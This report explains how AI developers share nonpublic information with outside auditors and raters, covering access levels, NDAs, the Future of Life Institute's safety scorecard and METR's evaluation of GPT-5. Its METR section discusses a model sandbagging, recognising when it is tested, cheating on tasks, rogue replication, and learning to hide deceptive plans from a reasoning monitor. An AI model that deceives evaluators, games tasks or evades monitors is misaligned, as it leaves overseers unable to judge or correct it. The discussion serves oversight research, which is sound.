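# Confidential Disclosure from AI Developers to Outside Auditors and Raters

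## What developers share in confidence, and with whom

The companies that train AI models (developers) have information about them that the public does not, including internal test results, how training went, incidents after release, and managers' reasons for judging a model safe enough to release. Some developers share part of this information with outside bodies that agree to limit what they repeat, an arrangement called a confidential channel. Accountants have worked this way since the nineteenth century, reading a company's private books and then signing a public opinion on its accounts. In AI the practice is a few years old, and the parties still dispute its terms.

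When a developer reports that its new model gives no serious help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, an auditor needs to know whether the testers tried a version with the safeguards removed. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal looks the same from outside whether or not the model has the knowledge. To tell the difference, a tester needs a "helpful-only" variant, a version of the model with little or no training to refuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists such variants among the things an outsider should be able to obtain. It also reports that system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, often omit the details of testing and sometimes do not name the outside testers.

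NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, observed in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that anyone can probe a released model without special permission. Such probing cannot establish which version the developer tested before release. The developer's own safety staff could quickly establish this, as could an outsider who had received that version or the test logs.

### Auditors, evaluators and raters

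"Outside assessor" here means any independent body that judges a developer's models or practices. An auditor checks the developer's claims or practices against a standard, using nonpublic evidence. An evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves. A rater grades or ranks several developers side by side. One organisation may do more than one of these jobs, and news reports often use the terms interchangeably, but the three usually work under different arrangements.

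| | Who starts the work | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The developer, or a law or customer that demands an audit | Usually the developer | The auditor owns the conclusion; the contract settles how much evidence the public sees |
| Evaluator | The developer by invitation, or the evaluator by request | The developer, donors or a government | Both sides negotiate it, often for each engagement |
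| Rater | The rater | The rater's own funders or customers | The rater, except for material it accepted in confidence |

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power was used in training, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or a company. An audit of a frontier developer (one whose models are at most a year behind the best) would combine both, with deep access to nonpublic information. In January 2026, they judged that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist.

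Money can bias an auditor's judgment. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from it for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep its client happy. Some AI evaluators try to avoid that position. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, is funded mainly by donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though they do give it large amounts of free model usage. Evaluators that refuse fees still depend on developers, because they need access to the models they study. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said of privileged access that evaluators "know that it comes at a cost."

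A rater that works only from public documents can start when it likes and publish what it likes, but it cannot answer the question about the helpful-only variant unless the developer has published the answer or agrees to share it.

### Access to the model, and to what surrounds it

The usual classification of what an assessor may see comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). They took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added their own category, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how a developer built and deployed a system.

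An assessor with black-box access sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs. A tester might ask it several hundred questions about pathogens and score the replies. Such testing can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because nobody can try every input. Black-box access to a product on sale is public, so it involves a confidential channel only when the model is unreleased or the developer supplies a variant that customers cannot buy.

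Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. An assessor can use these probabilities to guide a search for harmful outputs instead of guessing.

With white-box access, auditors can examine the whole system, including its weights (the numbers that training sets) and activations (the values inside the network as it processes an input), and can fine-tune the model, or train it further. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. To check whether a model treats conservatives and liberals differently, a black-box tester can only compare its replies, while a white-box tester can train a classifier on the model's internal representations. If the classifier cannot predict the user's professed politics from them, that is much stronger evidence that the model will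 not pander on this point. Auditors can also use fine-tuning to test whether an ability that the developer trained a model to hide comes back easily. In work that Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of the safety training in large language models.

Outside-the-box information covers training methods, source code, data, internal findings and deployment details. If assessors learn that the people whose judgments shaped the model came from an unrepresentative group, they know which biases to look for. Training data can show whether the model had already seen the test questions it later did well on. Internal test results let assessors spend their few weeks on what the developer did not test, and deployment details help them judge how the system will affect its users.

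The categories overlap slightly. Brundage and colleagues put helpful-only variants under outside-the-box access in one table and under access to the system in another. They also extend the idea beyond the model to board minutes, approval emails, records of computing use and interviews with staff. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adopts a scheme that sorts this wider material into structural, procedural, operational and technical information. Such records let an auditor check whether managers followed their own safety policy before a release, which the model's weights would not show.

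Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used simulations to test whether deeper access is always better. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how far it could see into the model. More queries and more computing power helped more than deeper access when the task was to measure the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access was decisive when the task was to catch a developer that passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. When the task was to detect lies by four large language models, most of the benefit came from the first hidden layer the auditor could read, and further access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

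The first two experiments used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so their figures should not be applied to frontier models. Still, the pattern suggests that if a developer won't let an assessor look inside a model, the assessor may be able to bargain for more queries instead when the task is to measure fairness. He has much less to bargain with if he suspects that the developer is doctoring the evidence.

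Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and rarely if ever saw training data or model internals.

### Why developers keep it secret

Protecting trade secrets is the most common reason given for confidentiality. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary query access can help a rival, because a determined user can infer features of a model from its outputs or train a cheaper imitation on them. Access to training methods and code would reveal more. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working on their premises might carry proprietary information to competitors. The fear is reasonable, but Casper and colleagues observe that developers regularly recruit researchers from one another, and that employees may therefore leak more than auditors do.

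Some information is dangerous if it leaks. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and a detailed account of how a model might assist a chemical attack could help someone carry one out. An assessor may want to keep such information secret as much as the developer does. Privacy is a separate reason for confidentiality. Usage records contain what people typed, and outsiders have extracted pieces of training data, some of it personal, just by querying models.

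Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) says leading developers refuse to open their training data because of legal and reputational risk as well as competition. An auditor may need that data to judge whether a developer used copyrighted work lawfully, and a plaintiff would want it for the same purpose. Brundage and colleagues, however, stress that a favourable audit could help a developer defend itself in court.

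These reasons justify much secrecy, but not all of it. Brundage and colleagues think they fall far short of explaining the gaps in what developers now publish. The hard cases involve facts that are both commercially valuable and necessary for judging a risk. A person with past dealings with the labs told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions. Readers of the redacted version cannot tell whether the missing passages would have helped a terrorist or embarrassed an executive, but someone who has read the full text can at least say whether the cuts were reasonable.

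*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators also have secrets to protect. A test loses its value once the developer can train on the questions, and an evaluator who queries a model through the developer's interface hands over those questions in plain text. The evaluator could instead run the model on its own machines. However, MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a technical report by Andrew Trask of OpenMined and his co-authors, who knew of no case in which a developer had handed over unencrypted frontier weights to protect a test.

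### What a non-disclosure agreement does

Developers ordinarily protect this information with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what the recipient may reveal. An NDA typically defines the confidential material, sets out who may see it and for what purpose, and makes the recipient liable for a breach. Reuters saw one contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its report without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly place such restrictions on the firms they work with.

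A developer that signs an NDA with an assessor still chooses what to hand over, and the NDA does not ensure that the material is complete or true. The NDA also does not settle who controls the report. That takes separate clauses on publication rights, which determine whether the developer may review, change or block what the assessor publishes. Without those clauses, control depends on how the NDA defines "confidential". If the definition covers every conclusion drawn from confidential material, the developer can in effect veto publication. OpenAI told Reuters that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, while it reserves a right of approval over reports by new ones.

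Keeping developers' information confidential takes more than a signed agreement. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, animal codenames for unreleased models, and mock questioning for new staff. METR warns in the policy that even confirming a lack of access to something gives information away. Staff must also base any comment on a developer only on public information. This last rule has a disadvantage for the public, since the people who know most about a developer can't draw on that knowledge when they comment.

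To reduce reliance on promises of confidentiality, Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms on the developer's premises and interfaces that let an assessor run white-box tests without copying the weights. They doubt that an NDA alone would bind outside auditors as firmly as it binds employees. In finance, regulators and professional standards reinforce such contracts.

### A channel and a published process

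Information also leaves or reaches a developer by other routes. In public reporting, the developer publishes information, for example in a system card, without requiring anyone to sign a confidentiality agreement. (Confusingly, some writers also use "transparency" for private disclosure to a regulator.) In whistleblowing, an employee passes on information without the employer's permission, often to a government agency, and needs legal protection for doing so. In flaw reporting, an outsider finds a weakness in a product and tells the developer, sometimes for a reward under a "bug bounty" programme. The outsider may learn nothing in return except that the developer has fixed the fault.

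The developer's permission defines a confidential channel, and people inside a company can disagree about how far that permission extends. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed that account.

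Developers can share information in confidence with outside organisations without any public rules for how to get access. Two organisations that know each other can sign a contract, which Brundage and colleagues say is the norm, and then share information. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early description of METR's position, in which several companies had given it nonpublic access for informal trials but it had no formal arrangements or commitments of access from them. Other evaluators had no published procedure for getting the same access.

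In a published process, the developer states who may request nonpublic information, whom to contact, what terms apply, and how and when it will decide. The developer doesn't have to reveal any of the information in the process and can still refuse requests, but an outsider can then see what they were refused and under which rule.

Written rules may also stay private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework for AI security in August 2026 and disclosed the details only to the companies taking part. Companies without an invitation could not read the rules. Under the framework, "trusted partners" would receive early access to advanced models, but it was unclear who those partners would be.

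## Public safety scorecards: the Future of Life Institute's survey and other ratings

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a public scorecard of nine AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, publishes it twice a year on its own initiative. The first edition appeared in December 2024. In the fourth edition, published in July 2026, no company earned an overall grade above C+.

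The Future of Life Institute says in a two-page summary that competition may reward profits over safety, and that it hopes to counter this by making safety practices "visible and comparable". This puts pressure on a company only if customers, journalists and legislators can see the basis for its grade, so the institute works mainly from public documents. It also sends the companies a survey, the closest it comes to asking for nonpublic information.

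### From desk research to a grade

The institute's staff first chose the companies, using a public model leaderboard from 11 April 2026 and considering which companies were still investing in advanced systems. They required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The final list was Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China; and Mistral from Europe.

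The scorecard has 37 indicators in six domains, with 35 kept from the previous edition. The risk assessment domain has six indicators, including whether outsiders tested the model before release and whether anyone independent checked the company's own evaluations. The other domains are current harms, safety frameworks (a developer's published rules for handling severe risks), existential safety, governance, and information sharing.

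Most of the evidence comes from desk research. Staff read system cards, research papers, policies, blog posts, testimony to government bodies and news reports, and added benchmark scores. They preferred the companies' own documents, but some practices that companies had not disclosed came from investigative journalism. A scorecard built on public evidence can include information a developer wanted to keep private, but only if someone else has already exposed it.

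The institute emailed its survey to the companies on 20 April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence a little over six weeks later, on 3 June. Its account of the method lists 35 questions, but the survey's introduction lists 34, which matches the total of the four parts: sixteen on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on the use of new models inside the company, and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had the same four parts with the same number of questions in each, which makes it easier to compare a company's answers over time.

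Staff organised their findings into grading sheets, with an entry for each company under each indicator, and labelled the survey answers. They also summarised the relevant Chinese, European and American state rules so that reviewers would not judge a Chinese company by American disclosure practices. On 3 June they sent the sheets to seven outside reviewers, most of them professors.

Reviewers graded the domains that matched their expertise from A to F against a fixed standard, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It publishes the evidence sheets and the averages but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Readers can therefore check the evidence but not how any one reviewer turned it into a grade.

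### Who answers the survey

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey in 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. Until then, xAI had not missed a survey since the first edition.

Participation had been growing until then. Five of the eight companies sent answers for the December 2025 edition, according to Fortune (2025). In the institute's announcement of the results, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) described this as a first and a "win for transparency", which implies that fewer companies answered for the December 2024 and July 2025 editions. Meta then joined and xAI dropped out, so the number of companies answering stayed at five while the number graded rose to nine.

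| Company | December 2025 survey | July 2026 survey | Overall score, July 2026 (A+ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Answered | Answered | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Answered | Answered | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Answered | Answered | 2.01 |
| Meta | No answer | Answered | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Answered | Answered | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No answer | No answer | 0.87 |
| xAI | Answered | No answer | 0.65 |
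| DeepSeek | No answer | No answer | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | No answer | 0.33 |

The five companies that answered the survey in 2026 hold the top five places. Answering must raise the grade slightly, because taking part is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If a reviewer weighted those ten equally, taking part would make up a tenth of that domain, or a sixtieth of the overall grade. Z.ai answered and received a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did not answer. A more likely explanation for the ranking is that companies that publish a lot about safety are also the ones that reply to surveys about it.

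### No answer stays private

In the survey's introduction, the Future of Life Institute writes, "Please do not share confidential information." It adds that it plans to publish all responses in full after grading, and it did so in an appendix to the report. Companies may skip any question they find difficult or inconvenient, but they cannot answer in confidence, so a developer that wants credit for a fact has to make it public.

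The institute publishes which companies received the survey, what it asked, when it stopped taking evidence and what it did with the replies. Developers have no comparable obligations. They may answer one year and ignore the survey the next, as xAI did, without giving a reason.

A company can still use the survey to reveal that a private document exists. In the whistleblowing section, companies can answer that they have a policy but have not made it public. Meta chose this option, explained that all its personnel can read the policy and that its public code of conduct contains a summary, and answered further questions about what the policy covers. Outsiders could not read the policy itself, but reviewers found its quality reasonable based on what Meta said publicly about it. They marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that forbids someone to criticise the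 company).

Z.ai tried something similar with less success. The survey includes a question on whether the company has a plan for keeping the artificial general intelligence it is trying to build safe and controllable. Z.ai replied that it has an internal plan but has not published it because the field is developing rapidly and the solutions remain uncertain. It did not describe the plan, which seems to have left reviewers little basis for giving it credit. They gave Z.ai an F for existential safety.

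### Two questions about outside testing

One question asks for the highest level of technical access that any outside evaluator had before the model's release. It offers five answers:

1. the standard interface, with its normal filters
2. the interface with the safety filters switched off
3. a helpful-only or base model with no filters
4. an interface for fine-tuning the model without safety checks
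5. direct access to the model's activations or weights

OpenAI and Meta chose the third answer. OpenAI added that evaluators who need it can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it replies. Google DeepMind chose the second answer and said its testers received the model without the mitigations relevant to their field. Anthropic left the question blank, and Z.ai had nothing to report because it had commissioned no outside tests.

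The difference between the second and third answers matters because switching off the filters around a model does not undo its training to refuse. None of the three companies that replied chose the fourth or fifth answer, so none reported giving outsiders white-box access.

The institute thus learned from a multiple-choice question what a rater working from public documents would most want to know, although OpenAI's system card had already mentioned outside researchers working with variants that refuse less. The institute relied on the company's answer and did not examine the model that the evaluators received, their test logs or their contracts.

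Another survey question covers who controls the publication of evaluators' findings, and companies could tick several answers. Google DeepMind ticked one, saying that it publishes its own summary and has the final say over the text. Anthropic ticked two, saying that it publishes its own summary and that evaluators publish independently after the company reviews and possibly redacts their findings. Meta's answer is missing.

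OpenAI ticked five of the answers and added a note on each. Evaluators may publish without approval if they test the model after its release. Pre-release results fall under an NDA and need OpenAI's prior approval, which OpenAI says protects confidential information. OpenAI also makes the final decision on what goes into its system cards, but it first shows evaluators its summaries of their work so they can check the facts. Some findings stay internal, partly because some evaluators, including government institutes, prefer that.

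These terms are compatible with what OpenAI told Reuters about not seeking approval over full reports if the approval covers only confidential passages. The survey has no question about how the NDA defines "confidential".

One possible survey answer was that the company had promised in advance to publish an independently written report in its model card without redactions, but no company chose that answer.

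For the 2026 edition, the institute also began asking about each evaluator's financial and commercial ties to the developer. OpenAI listed three evaluators with no financial ties to it: the US and British government testing institutes and METR. It omitted Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, although it had named all three when the survey asked for testers without such ties. Google DeepMind disclosed that it pays its testers and said it has measures to keep payment from depending on their conclusions. The Future of Life Institute decided that such payments limit the independence of the tests at both companies, a judgment it could make only because both had volunteered the information.

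### What the grades cannot distinguish

The institute cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It also acknowledges that, because companies control what they disclose, it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy or poor implementation.

The institute's own example is the security of model weights. Companies rarely publish how much they invest in protecting their weights from theft, so the institute instead looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks that their models pose. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the grading sheet includes a 96% success rate on a set of 35 hacking challenges. That figure helps a reviewer judge whether the model could help someone break into a computer, but not how hard it would be to break into Anthropic. Two companies could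 publish identical results even if one guarded its weights closely and the other barely guarded them at all.

Published security plans do count towards ratings. In the safety frameworks domain, reviewers credited Google DeepMind for matching its risks to security levels developed by the research organisation RAND. But the reviewers could see only the plan, which costs less than the guards and hardware it calls for.

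The grades for risk assessment show how hard it is to interpret a lack of disclosure. Z.ai stated in its survey response that it had commissioned no outside tests of its model before release. For Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, the staff found no public mention of such tests. All four companies received an F in this domain, although only Z.ai had given a direct answer. The grading scale defines an F as having no credible assessment and leaving serious harm uncontrolled. That may well be accurate for all four, but a company that had tested its model carefully and published nothing could have received the same grade.

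Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some found little to evaluate on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. There would also be no reports if employees were afraid to speak, and the institute notes that a lack of reports does not demonstrate accountability.

Candid answers can even count against a company. The survey asks whether outside tests came before or after a model went into broad use inside the company, and OpenAI answered that they came after. The institute criticised OpenAI for leaving the period of internal use largely unassessed and recommended that it evaluate those risks earlier. The criticism seems fair, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify their timing, and neither received the same recommendation. OpenAI still led the risk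 assessment domain, so its candour did it little harm, but a company lawyer would notice which answer drew criticism.

Information that developers share privately with others is also hard to grade. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement under which members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum reported that members had shared such information, but it did not reveal which companies had done so or what incidents they had reported. Reviewers could give credit for the agreement but could not judge how members used it. Anthropic and OpenAI also require participants in their bug bounty programs to sign NDAs, so the institute can list the programs' scope and rewards but not what participants found.

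The problem is larger in China, where regulators can require algorithm filings and security assessments before a product's release. A Chinese developer may therefore tell its government a good deal that it does not publish. The institute accepts that this may partly explain why Chinese companies have made few voluntary commitments. It explained the legal requirements to its reviewers, but they still cannot see what any particular company filed.

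### Rating frameworks and rating transparency

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, grades only the safety frameworks that companies publish, and last updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and supporting evidence for one of its six domains, but its own reviewers assign the scores. The indicators cover how a company identifies risks, turns them into measurable thresholds, treats them and assigns responsibility for them.

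Private information cannot improve a score of this kind, because raters grade the published text. If a developer has strict internal rules but no public framework, SaferAI has nothing to rate. More worryingly, a developer could publish an excellent framework and ignore it, and its score might not fall until someone outside found out. In its survey, the institute goes a little further by asking how much of the framework is in operation, though the answers are the companies' own assessments. OpenAI said implementation was in progress, Anthropic and Meta said it was mostly done, and Google DeepMind said it was complete.

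The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford University researchers first published in October 2023, measures how much developers disclose about their models. For the May 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers for reports and published the new information in them. Previously private information could raise a developer's score only if the developer agreed to make it public, so sharing it with the researchers in confidence did not raise the score.

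Giving no credit for undisclosed practices, however good, suits a transparency index because its score measures disclosure. The same rule causes more trouble for the AI Safety Index, because readers will take an F for risk assessment as a judgment on the company's safety rather than on how much it publishes.

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process also uses a public questionnaire. Developers can choose to report their safety and governance practices, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body, publishes every submission in full. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have taken part, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have not. The OECD does not grade the answers, but the Future of Life Institute counts participation as one of its indicators.

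### Whether to credit only public evidence

The main argument for using only public evidence is that anyone can check the grade. Two discrepancies in the 2026 index show why this is useful. On a question about changes to a model between its final tests and its release, OpenAI's published entry discusses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same words as Google DeepMind's entry, which looks like a copying error. Google DeepMind also answered that its safety framework was fully implemented, while the grading sheet that reviewers used lists implementation as still in progress. These discrepancies need not have changed a grade, but an outsider can find them in an afternoon, which would be impossible if the answers were confidential.

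Public evidence also keeps a rater independent. A rater that accepted private briefings would have to sign an NDA, and would then face the disputes over redaction and approval that evaluators already have. It would also tend to favour companies with the staff and willingness to brief it. Public evidence also takes few resources to use. Zach Stein-Perlman tracked developers' safety work and safety claims on two websites, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, and the institute drew on the first for its own evidence.

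Finally, the rule gives companies a reason to publish. If a private assurance earned as much credit as a public document, a developer would have less reason to produce the document, and the institute would lose some of the pressure it set out to create.

Under this rule, a company gets no credit for sound practices it keeps secret, even if it spends heavily on protecting its weights and sensibly declines to describe the protection to potential thieves. Over time, this could lead companies to favour practices that look good in print. The problem is worst where publication is dangerous. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies may cite the hazards of publishing biological information as a reason to limit transparency, and it considers independent scrutiny especially necessary there. A rater that credits only public evidence can do little in such a case except lower the company's score.

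The seriousness of this drawback depends on what a rater could do with private information. The institute could not have verified a confidential claim about weight security any better than a public one. An unverified private claim is worth less than an unverified public one, because employees, journalists and regulators who know better can contradict a false public statement. The rule therefore seems right for a rater that cannot check claims. The argument for it is much weaker when a rater can inspect the evidence, as credit rating agencies do when they accept confidential information from the companies they rate.

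A rater can also give credit for a company's secret practices without seeing them, if an auditor has reviewed them and published an opinion. The AI Safety Index already has an indicator for this, which covers whether independent experts have checked a company's own evaluations of dangerous capabilities, how much data they could see, and whether their findings were published without redactions. In the 2026 grading sheets, the entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned". Elsewhere in the same report, the institute credits Anthropic's safety framework for including external reviews of the company's risk reports, perhaps because it treats a provision in a framework separately from a completed check of one model's evaluations.

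## OpenAI and METR: the assessment of GPT-5

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on course to lose control of them. On 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5, METR published "Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5" on its website. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* presents the report as the result of a partnership with OpenAI, unlike METR's tests of several Chinese models, which did not involve the developers.

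METR had worked with OpenAI on at least six earlier reports. For GPT-5 it also obtained written answers about how OpenAI had trained the model. METR relied on those answers in its conclusions, but readers got only a summary of them.

### What METR concluded

METR spent three weeks assessing gpt-5-thinking, the version of the model meant for harder problems. Its conclusions, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), were tentative. METR judged the model unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It also thought the model was unlikely to be able to seriously mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or carry out "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the resources to run independently and evades attempts to shut it down. METR expected this to hold after one more improvement as large as the step from o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model,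 to GPT-5.

The main measurement behind these conclusions was the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. METR estimated this at about 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. The figure for o3 was 1 hour 30 minutes.

METR also used another AI model, o4-mini, to search GPT-5's written reasoning from 789 test runs for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It found no clear evidence. But when METR's staff read some of the reasoning themselves, they found that GPT-5 sometimes considered whether it was being tested, and that in one run it correctly identified the test.

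METR could not tell from test scores alone why GPT-5 had a measured time horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes. The model might really fail at longer tasks, or it might have recognised the test and held back. OpenAI might have suppressed some of the model's abilities in training, or its staff might have a tool that gets much more out of the model. OpenAI had information that would help METR distinguish between these explanations.

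### The assurance checklist

METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about facts on which METR's conclusions depended. METR wanted to confirm that training had not made the results misleading, that the model was unlikely to be much better than its predecessors at sandbagging or sabotage, and that OpenAI's evidence agreed with METR's. OpenAI published summaries of six of its answers in the system card.

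| What OpenAI told METR | What could follow if it were false |
|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities | Someone could restore abilities that METR's tests had missed |
| The model had been under no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning | Innocent-looking reasoning would tell METR little |
| The measured capabilities fitted the trend expected from the increase in training compute | The model might be a bigger jump than METR's tests showed |
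| It had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume | METR's monitor might miss more than METR expected |
| It knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results | OpenAI's own tests might show a more dangerous model |
| It knew of no techniques or internal tools that drastically improve performance | OpenAI's staff, or a thief, could do more with the model than METR could |

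METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits the checklist with increasing the organisation's confidence that the test results were not misleading. According to the system card, the background information allowed METR to be much more confident than in its previous pre-release evaluations.

Still, these were OpenAI's statements about itself. To prove that nobody had trained the model to hide its reasoning, METR would have needed to examine the training code and the records of what OpenAI rewarded. When METR used the checklist again in November 2025, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it said that it had assumed the answers were true and had not independently verified them.

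The wording also leaves room for honest error. "No known evidence" depends on whom OpenAI asked before answering, and "no direct training pressure" does not rule out unintended indirect pressure. Still, a developer cannot later deny what it claimed in writing as easily as it could deny an informal assurance.

### If one answer were false

If, contrary to its answer, OpenAI had penalised GPT-5 during training whenever the model's written reasoning contained a plan to deceive, the model might have stopped deceiving. But it might also have learned to deceive without writing down the plan, and METR's monitor, which could read only what the model wrote, might then have missed the deception.

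METR reported in November that a later monitor, built on GPT-5, had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging reasoning. A reader might start by thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and assume that the monitor would catch such a model 79% of the time and never flag an honest one. If the monitor finds nothing, the reader should lower the estimate to about 2%. But if the model has learned to keep its plans out of its reasoning altogether, the monitor will find nothing whether or not the model is sandbagging, so the estimate should stay at 10%.

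METR would then have lost much of its evidence that GPT-5 could not mislead researchers. The time horizon would also become a minimum. GPT-5 could handle tasks of about 2 hours 15 minutes, but METR would not know how much longer a task it could manage if it tried. METR could therefore no longer rely on the figure for its other conclusions, which ruled out a tenfold acceleration of AI research and rogue replication.

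METR also argued that faking the results strategically without getting caught would probably require abilities well beyond those of current models. But it again relied partly on background information from OpenAI in doubting that GPT-5 had made such a leap.

METR's tests offer some support for OpenAI's answer. GPT-5 wrote openly in its reasoning about being tested, and METR detected many cases of cheating on tasks by reviewing that reasoning. A model that had learned to hide suspicious thoughts would probably have hidden some of this reasoning. This is weaker evidence than the training records would be, but METR gathered it without relying on OpenAI's statements.

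### The checklist's second use

For example, when METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it sent OpenAI the checklist on 5 November 2025 and received answers to the most critical parts five days later. On 11 November OpenAI told METR which version of the model was final. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR produced its main results after the warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Without the warning, METR could have carefully measured a faulty model and published the results.

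METR also added questions, including whether OpenAI relied on the model for critical safety work inside the company. OpenAI answered that it did not. Another addition concerned an upper limit on the time horizon OpenAI's models might reach within six months. To estimate this, METR had to guess how long OpenAI had possessed a similarly capable model before releasing this one. It assumed 60 days and calculated a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which it rounded up generously to 20 hours.

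OpenAI then gave METR confidential information about these assumptions, and METR became more confident in the limit. The entry for this item in the published table states only that OpenAI shared confidential information. Readers could not examine the evidence, but they could wait to see whether the forecast held. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR later measured GPT-5.4 at about 6 hours, or about 13 if it counted runs in which the model had cheated. Both figures are below the limit.

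METR later relied on similar written answers from Anthropic.

### Approval and redactions

METR evaluated GPT-5 under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams required review and approval of METR's report before publication. METR disclosed both terms in the report's "note on independence".

Lucas Sato, a member of METR's technical staff, listed the redactions in a reply on the online forum LessWrong. METR had removed further details and specific language about the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered the review reasonable for a public post that METR did not intend as "a robust formal oversight artifact".

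METR explained its position more fully in November, when it accepted the same terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would look for confidential material and not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public. But it acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on nonpublic information, and it warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

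This defence justifies a check for leaked secrets, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed a right of approval that also covered METR's conclusions. The GPT-5 case does not show how far METR could rely on the informal understanding, because METR's findings were mostly reassuring and OpenAI had little reason to block them. If METR had found a serious danger by relying on the checklist, its freedom to report it would have depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

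Readers cannot check Sato's statement that the redactions changed nothing. It deserves some weight, because he had seen the full text and METR's reputation would suffer if he were wrong. But a careful reader would most want to see the exact wording of the checklist, since a qualifier such as "direct" or "known" can change what an answer guarantees. Readers also see only the reports that OpenAI approved.

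METR was candid about these limits, but OpenAI's system card does not include its warning alongside its conclusions. The card's METR section contains the four conclusions and the summary of the checklist but does not mention OpenAI's right to approve METR's report. It does include METR's observation that testing came late. If METR had found a significant risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because a model can cause these kinds of harm while its developer is using it internally or after someone steals it.

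### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

OpenAI set out its general approach in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which it published on 19 November, the same day as METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It described three kinds of work:

- **Independent evaluations**, in which outside teams apply their own methods to a model, as METR did with GPT-5.
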